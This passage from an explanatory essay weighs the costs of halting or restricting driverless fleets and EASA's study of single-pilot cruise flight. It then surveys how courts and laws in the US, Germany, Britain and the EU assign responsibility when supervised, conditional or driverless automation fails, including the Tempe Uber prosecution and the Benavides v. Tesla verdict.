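Halting a fleet also carries risks. Cars that stop where they are can block intersections and fire engines. If people then take the same trips with human drivers, more of them may get hurt. By Waymo's own figures, human drivers would have about 12 more injury crashes than its cars over 4 million miles, the distance its fleet drives in a week. A halt is worth these risks if a fault has made the cars much more dangerous than usual, but a narrower restriction would often be better.

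California's DMV can impose such restrictions, limiting a company's fleet size and where, how fast and in what weather its cars operate. Local emergency officials can send a company a message declaring an area off limits, and the company then has two minutes from receiving it to direct its cars to leave.

### Narrower operating conditions

Excluding the most dangerous conditions can remove much of the risk while reducing service only slightly. Suppose a car has one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours on average, and half of these failures happen in the 5% of hours it spends near roadworks or in heavy rain. Its failure rate is then 1 in 10,000 hours in those conditions and 1 in 190,000 in all others. With *d* at 0.5 and *H* at $1 million, a monitor is worth $50 an hour in the dangerous conditions and $2.63 in the rest.

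A company paying monitors $30 an hour should therefore put one in the car for the difficult 5% of driving time, or not drive then, and leave the car unsupervised the rest of the time. California's November order against Waymo had a similar effect, since specialists returned to the driver's seat only on freeways. This approach works only if the company can predict the difficult conditions or the car can recognize them, and a monitor may not arrive in time for a sudden storm.

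### One pilot awake in cruise

Aircraft manufacturers want to let one pilot sleep during the cruise phase of long flights while the other flies alone with the autopilot on. Both would be at the controls for takeoff and landing. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) recently commissioned a study of whether this could be as safe as having two pilots in the cockpit throughout.

*Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) draws on interviews, a survey of European pilots and two simulator experiments. Pilots are already sometimes alone in the cockpit. European guidance describes naps of up to 45 minutes, followed by 20 minutes to recover. Under the concept tested in the simulators, the second pilot would be away for 150 minutes, including time to wake up.

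One of the second pilot's jobs is to notice if the first becomes ill or falls asleep. In an older simulation, pilots took an average of 90 seconds to notice that a colleague was subtly incapacitated. Rutten and colleagues found no instrument that could detect as wide a range of problems as a second pilot can. A flight attendant could look in every 15 minutes, but would discover a collapsed pilot after 7.5 minutes on average and might miss subtler signs. Many cargo flights have no cabin crew.

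A second pilot also catches mistakes. In one simulated flight, a passenger fell ill and the lone pilot chose the wrong airport for a diversion. The error went uncorrected until the resting pilot returned and the two reviewed the decision together.

The sleeping pilot would be slow to take over. Grogginess after waking can impair a person for up to 35 minutes. In one experiment, most pilots found it hard to follow a procedure that kept the newly woken pilot out of decisions for a fixed time. If the cabin suddenly lost pressure at 35,000 feet, the sleeping pilot might have only 15 seconds to wake up, understand the problem and put on an oxygen mask.

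The pilot who stays at the controls can also become drowsy. In the fatigue experiment, 80% of crews reported high fatigue while one pilot was flying alone. Several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep, and they also reported being bored. Rutten and colleagues found a lack of evidence on how long periods alone in the cockpit affect pilots, so being alone may not have caused the fatigue or boredom. Healthy pilots also average a little over two hours between toilet breaks, but the lone pilot can't leave the seat.

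Some results were more favorable. Lone pilots rated their workload as comfortable or lower in the fatigue experiment, and crews handled an engine fire equally well whether or not they had just cut short a rest period. But few crews took part, and the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire started.

Rutten and colleagues concluded that equivalent safety "can currently not be demonstrated". They did not show that flying with one pilot awake would cause more accidents, or estimate an accident rate for it. The manufacturers had not given them details of the systems meant to replace the second pilot. Like the rule about monitoring automation, the equivalent-safety standard keeps the second pilot in place until someone shows that flying without that pilot is as safe.

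The savings also looked small. Rutten and colleagues expected no economic benefit unless regulators relaxed the limits on pilots' flying hours, and airlines would have to pay for new equipment and training. With so little to gain, even a small loss of safety would be hard to justify.

The sleeping pilot was such a problem partly because an airliner over the ocean has to keep flying while its second pilot wakes up, whereas a driverless taxi that needs help can usually stop and wait for an answer.

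EASA suspended its work on the idea after the study, according to Airport Technology. Pilots' unions had opposed the idea. IFALPA, the international pilots' federation, doubts that anyone could ever reduce the risks to a tolerable level. The study's conclusions are less pessimistic. It lists what new systems would have to do, such as detect an incapacitated pilot about as well as a colleague would and cross-check the lone pilot's decisions.

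## Who is legally responsible when automation fails

A remote assistant in Michigan gave a wrong answer that sent an empty Waymo past a school bus in Austin. If the car had hit a child, a court might have considered whether the assistant, the engineers who decided when the car should ask for help, or Waymo itself was responsible. The rule about monitoring starts from the premise that people are responsible for what automation does, but it does not specify which people. Legislators and courts have assigned responsibility differently for supervised, conditional and driverless operation.

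### Control and knowledge

A common principle is that people should answer only for what they could know about and control. Philosophers usually accept two similar conditions for moral responsibility, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018). The *control condition* requires that a person had enough control over what they did, and the *epistemic condition* requires that they understood enough about the act and its consequences for blame to be fair. *Moral Responsibility*, in the same encyclopedia, describes one standard view, that having control means the person could have acted otherwise.

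These conditions matter more for punishment than for compensation. It would be unjust to imprison someone for a crash they couldn't have prevented. But an insurer can pay the victim even if nobody did anything wrong, so the party that pays may not be the one that can be punished.

A driver supervising a Level 2 car seems to meet the control condition because they can brake at any moment, but that doesn't mean they can stay ready to brake for hundreds of hours. In the Volvo test-track experiment, some drivers hit an obstacle they were looking at. They had control but misjudged what the car would do.

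A driver who picks up a phone has a weaker excuse. He may not know that a truck has stopped ahead, but his own choice caused that ignorance, and many philosophers trace the blame back to the choice.

### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that a human operator can similarly protect a technological system by taking the blame for a failure the operator had little control over.

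One of Elish's main examples is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the water that carried heat away from the reactor. The reactor shut down as designed, but a relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained out. The operators thought there was too much water and switched off the emergency pumps.

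The control room had no direct display of a critical water level, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. Managers had also known about the clogging for weeks and kept the reactor running. Newspapers still blamed human error. The operators controlled the pumps but had misleading information about the reactor, so they met the control condition for responsibility much better than the epistemic one.

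Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but objects to treating their actions separately from the decisions of designers, managers and regulators. Much of the evidence comes from press coverage, which doesn't settle who was legally responsible. The company that ran the plant later faced criminal charges over its leak tests before the accident, and pleaded guilty to one count in 1984.

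Canellas and Haga (2020), who research automation in aviation and the military, compare Level 2 automation in cars to a two-person job in which only your teammate has the instructions. Your teammate may stop without notice and leave you to finish the job, and any failure will be entirely your fault. In *Unsafe At Any Level*, they argue that decades of research made accidents under this arrangement foreseeable, and that a designer can be liable for leaving out a precaution against a known kind of accident.

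### Why name a responsible person at all?

Keeping a named person responsible encourages care, because a driver who may have to pay for a crash, or go to prison for it, has a reason to stay off the phone. Somebody should also answer for the harm. Otherwise, if each engineer did a reasonable job and the driver could not have foreseen the failure, an injured pedestrian might have nobody to hold to account.

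The threat of punishment works better on choices than on lapses of attention. A driver who fears punishment can put the phone in the glove compartment, but can't keep their attention from fading after half an hour. To protect pedestrians, the law could hold a company responsible, since a company usually has more money than a driver and can change the design.

US courts often judge negligence with a formula named after the judge Learned Hand. A party is negligent if it omits a precaution whose burden *B* is less than the probability of harm *P* times the size of the loss *L*:

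*B* < *P* × *L*.

Suppose a software change costs $20 a car and prevents crashes that each cause $10 million of harm. Leaving it out is negligent if it would have prevented more than one such crash per 500,000 cars. The formula is harder to apply to a human monitor. Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* gives the example of a doctor who must verify a tumor that software detected from patterns humans can't see. The burden of checking is then effectively infinite, so the doctor may not be negligent for not checking.

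Htin would hold a company negligent if it assigned a person to oversee AI without designing the job around human abilities and training that person for failures. This would put responsibility on the party that decides how much control the overseer really has.

### The prosecution of the Tempe operator

After Uber's test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, prosecutors considered the criminal liability of both the operator, who had been looking down, and the company. *Uber Cleared Over Arizona Pedestrian's Self-Driving Car Death* (Meyer, 2019) reported that a county attorney found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber in March 2019. According to Jones Day (2019), her office did not explain why. She recommended that an expert work out what a person in the driver's seat would or should have seen that night, which is close to asking whether the operator met the epistemic condition. Uber settled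 with the victim's family.

Prosecutors charged the operator with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports both sides' arguments. The prosecutor said her "one job and one job only" was to keep her eyes on the road. Her lawyers said she had been reading work messages while the television show played on a second phone. They argued that Uber had made a crash inevitable by putting one person in the car instead of two.

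Htin, who calls the operator a "liability sponge", is too generous in treating her streaming as an example of the vigilance decrement, because putting a phone away is much easier than preventing a gradual loss of attention. But the operator's guilt doesn't clear Uber, which controlled the staffing, the emergency braking and the checks on operators, and knew from earlier phone violations that operators would look away. Elish's description therefore fits the criminal case fairly well, since only the operator was sentenced.

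### Benavides v. Tesla

A civil jury in Florida divided the blame differently. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot near his home in Key Largo when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at 62 mph and hit a parked SUV, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it. Benavides Leon died, and Angulo was severely injured.

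According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), the driver, McGee, admitted that driving safely was his responsibility and that he would have had a clear view of the intersection for at least 1,000 feet, or about 11 seconds at his speed. He had also pressed the accelerator, overriding Autopilot's 45 mph limit for that road. But he thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" and expected it to stop for a parked car.

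Tesla had evidence that McGee was misusing Autopilot. In three months, it had locked him out 23 times for inattention. He often got around this by pulling over, shifting into Park and back into Drive, and switching Autopilot on again. Tesla's manual restricted the steering feature to highways and limited-access roads, but the car let him use it on a two-lane rural road. Shortly before the crash, the car detected the stop sign, the end of the road, the SUV and a pedestrian, but it did not brake or sound a warning.

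Tesla argued that McGee was the sole cause. Judge Beth Bloom sent the case to a jury because an injury can have several legal causes, and a driver who accepts responsibility is not necessarily *alone* responsible. In August 2025 the jurors put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla, according to Marquette University Law School. McGee had already settled. The award against Tesla was:

| | Amount |
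|---|---|
| Compensation to Benavides's estate | $19.5 million |
| Compensation to Angulo | $23.1 million |
| Punitive damages, shared between them | $200 million |
| Total | $242.6 million |

Tesla has to pay a third of the roughly $129 million in compensation and all of the punitive damages, which are meant as punishment. Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026).

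Tesla has appealed. In July, Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to overturn the verdict or at least limit punitive damages to three times Tesla's share of the compensation, or about $128 million, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. If the court instead used the full $129 million in compensation, the $200 million in punitive damages would be only about one and a half times that amount.

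Business groups also want the court to overturn the verdict. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argues that Florida law doesn't require foolproof products, and that no car sold in 2019 would have prevented this crash. It says the features the plaintiffs wanted, such as limits on where Autopilot works and cameras that watch the driver, were not customary in the industry at the time. It also warns that punishing companies for leaving out extra safety features will discourage them from offering any.

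The Chamber has a point about hindsight, since Florida judges a product by what was technically possible when the company made it. But the plaintiffs' experts testified that Cadillac's Super Cruise already worked only on approved roads, and the NTSB had recommended such limits in 2017. A longer lockout for drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings would have needed only software. It is less certain that the lockout would have saved Benavides, because one of the plaintiffs' own experts conceded that McGee might have reached for his phone even without Autopilot.

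The verdict doesn't settle how other courts will decide, and California juries cleared Tesla in two Autopilot trials in 2023. But the Florida case shows that requiring the driver to watch doesn't always protect the manufacturer from liability, especially when the manufacturer has records of the driver failing to watch.

Companies also control much of the evidence about what they knew. Electrek reports that the judge sanctioned Tesla after a researcher recovered crash data that the company had told the plaintiffs did not exist.

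### Before and after a takeover request

Mercedes began selling Drive Pilot, a Level 3 system for heavy highway traffic, in Germany in 2022. It originally worked at up to 60 km/h (37 mph). While the system is on, German law lets the driver look away from the road. The driver must take over without delay when the car requests it, or when it should be obvious that the car can no longer drive itself. A driver who ignores a burst tire is therefore at fault even if the car hasn't issued a request.

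Mercedes has said it will accept responsibility for crashes that Drive Pilot causes while a customer is using it correctly. Manufacturers are already liable for defective products, so this promise is narrower than it sounds. In Germany, the victim can claim from the insurer of the car's owner without proving that anyone was at fault. The insurer can then try to recover the money from Mercedes.

The hardest cases arise during the handover. Drive Pilot gives the driver ten seconds to take over, during which a car at 60 km/h travels 167 meters. If the driver doesn't respond, the car stops itself. Suppose the driver takes the wheel after three seconds and hits a motorcycle one second later. The driver was in control, but drivers in Pipkorn's experiments looked at the road less than usual for up to 15 seconds after a takeover request. A court that considered only who was steering could make the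 driver a "moral crumple zone", someone blamed for a crash they had limited control over. It would be fairer to ask what a careful driver could have noticed in four seconds.

### Driverless cars in Britain, Germany and California

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates a separate legal status, the *user-in-charge*, for a person who sits where a driver would but isn't driving. While an approved system drives, this person can't be guilty of offenses that arise from the driving, such as speeding or running a red light. The immunity ends when the person takes control or the time allowed for a takeover runs out. The user-in-charge must still be fit to drive and remains responsible for matters such as insurance.

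An authorized company is responsible for how the car drives. If there is no user-in-charge, as in a driverless taxi, a licensed operator oversees the journey. Regulators can fine either company or withdraw its permission. Giving regulators false safety information, or withholding it, is a crime, with heavier penalties if someone is killed or seriously injured as a result. The vehicle's insurer pays victims first and can then claim against whoever was at fault. The government plans to bring the main provisions into force in the second half of 2027.

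Germany allowed driverless operation in approved areas in 2021. A human *technical supervisor* must be able to switch the vehicle off remotely and approve maneuvers it proposes when it can't continue. The supervisor doesn't have to watch continuously and isn't legally the driver. Whether or not the supervisor made a mistake, a victim can claim from the owner's insurer, up to €10 million per accident for deaths and injuries, which is twice the limit for an ordinary car. The supervisor is personally liable only if at fault.

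Police in California could stop a driverless car but had nobody to ticket, as happened in September 2025 when San Bruno officers pulled over an empty Waymo after an illegal U-turn. New rules from the California DMV let police send the manufacturer a "Notice of AV Noncompliance" when its car commits a moving violation. Companies had until July 1, 2026, to comply with the law behind these rules, according to *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* (Zhou, 2026).

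The DMV didn't mention a fine for each notice in its announcement. The greater threat to a company is losing part of its permit, as Waymo did when the DMV barred its driverless cars from freeways. Such a restriction can affect a company's whole fleet, while a human driver who collects tickets can lose only their own license.

These arrangements differ in what decides who is responsible:

| Arrangement | Who must watch | Who pays the victim | Who can be punished | What decides responsibility |
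|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 2, Florida | The driver | The driver, and the manufacturer if the design was defective | The driver, and the manufacturer through punitive damages | Who had control, and how safe the design was |
| Level 3, Germany | Nobody continuously, but the driver must respond | The owner's insurer | The driver, for ignoring a request or an obvious problem | Approval of the system, then who had control |
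| Driverless, Britain | The licensed operator oversees the journey | The vehicle's insurer | The companies | Approval |
| Driverless, Germany | The technical supervisor, when the vehicle needs help | The owner's insurer | The owner or supervisor, for failing in their duties | Approval, then each party's duties |
| Driverless, California | Nobody continuously | The company or its insurer | The company, mainly through its permit | The permit |

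None of these arrangements requires proof that the car is safe in all foreseeable conditions before the person inside can stop monitoring it. Under the British, German and Californian driverless rules, an authority reviews evidence and grants permission, much as under the UN regulation. The car can still fail after that, but the law specifies in advance who is responsible.

### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

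The European Union's AI Act applies a version of the monitoring rule to many other kinds of automation. Article 14 requires companies to design "high-risk" AI systems, including many medical devices and hiring tools, so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice faults, reject or reverse its output and stop it. The oversight must match the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting, so it need not be continuous. Article 14 does not apply directly to cars, trains and aircraft, which have their own EU safety laws.

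Article 14 explicitly requires that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Awareness is a weak remedy, though. Htin cites a 2016 experiment in which people followed a robot guide toward a blocked exit during a simulated fire, even though the robot had malfunctioned earlier and another way out was clearly marked. Overseers also need both time to check the machine's output and information from another source to check it against. Another article requires organizations that use high-risk AI to choose overseers with the necessary training and authority.

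Companies that break these requirements risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. The Act doesn't decide who compensates a victim, so national courts or employers could still blame the overseer. Htin describes how people can blame social workers who use software to assess risks to children, either for ignoring the data if they override the software and a child dies, or for following a biased recommendation.

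Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight for as long as a high-risk system is in use, even if the system has been proven safe. The original start date for most high-risk systems was August 2, 2026. Amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 would delay it to December 2, 2027, at the latest, or August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

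### The EU Product Liability Directive

A separate law, the revised Product Liability Directive, covers compensation for harm caused by products that go on sale after December 9, 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product. A victim has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

Proving a case can be difficult with a neural network, so the directive helps victims with evidence. If the manufacturer refuses to obey a court order to disclose data, the court presumes a defect. The directive also has a presumption for technically complex cases, but it is narrower than Htin suggests. It applies only if the victim faces excessive difficulty in proving the case and also shows that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely.

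Under the directive, a manufacturer owes an innocent victim the same amount even if a human monitor was careless. Under this rule, a court that valued the losses in the Florida case at $129 million could have made Tesla pay all of it, and Tesla could then have tried to recover McGee's share from him. Tesla would not have owed punitive damages, and European courts usually award much less compensation than American juries.

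A product can be defective even if a regulator approved it. But the manufacturer can usually defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time. Showing that its own engineers didn't think of the problem isn't enough. For example, the defense would be weak if the automation failed because of a mattress on a foggy road, since anyone could have thought of that.

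### Who answers for an autonomous diagnosis

In medicine, some professional guidance puts liability on the maker when no doctor checks the result. The American Medical Association's policy says that developers of autonomous diagnostic systems are best placed to manage liability for a misdiagnosis or system failure and must accept it, for example by carrying insurance. The maker of the eye-screening system IDx-DR already accepts this liability in its contracts.

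This fits the control condition well, because a family doctor who can't read retinal photographs can't catch a wrong result, while the maker chooses the training data and the threshold for a positive test. The clinic still controls other steps. If it sends home a patient whose photographs were too poor for the software to grade, the maker has a good argument that the clinic should be liable for any missed disease.

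The policy covers autonomous systems, and responsibility is different when software only advises. The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license US doctors, expects doctors to remain responsible for how they respond to AI recommendations. Adding a doctor's signature can therefore shift responsibility away from the maker even if it adds little safety. A UK radiologist who has to sign off a normal report from very accurate software may have only seconds for the X-ray, but will still have to explain the signature if the software missed a tumor.
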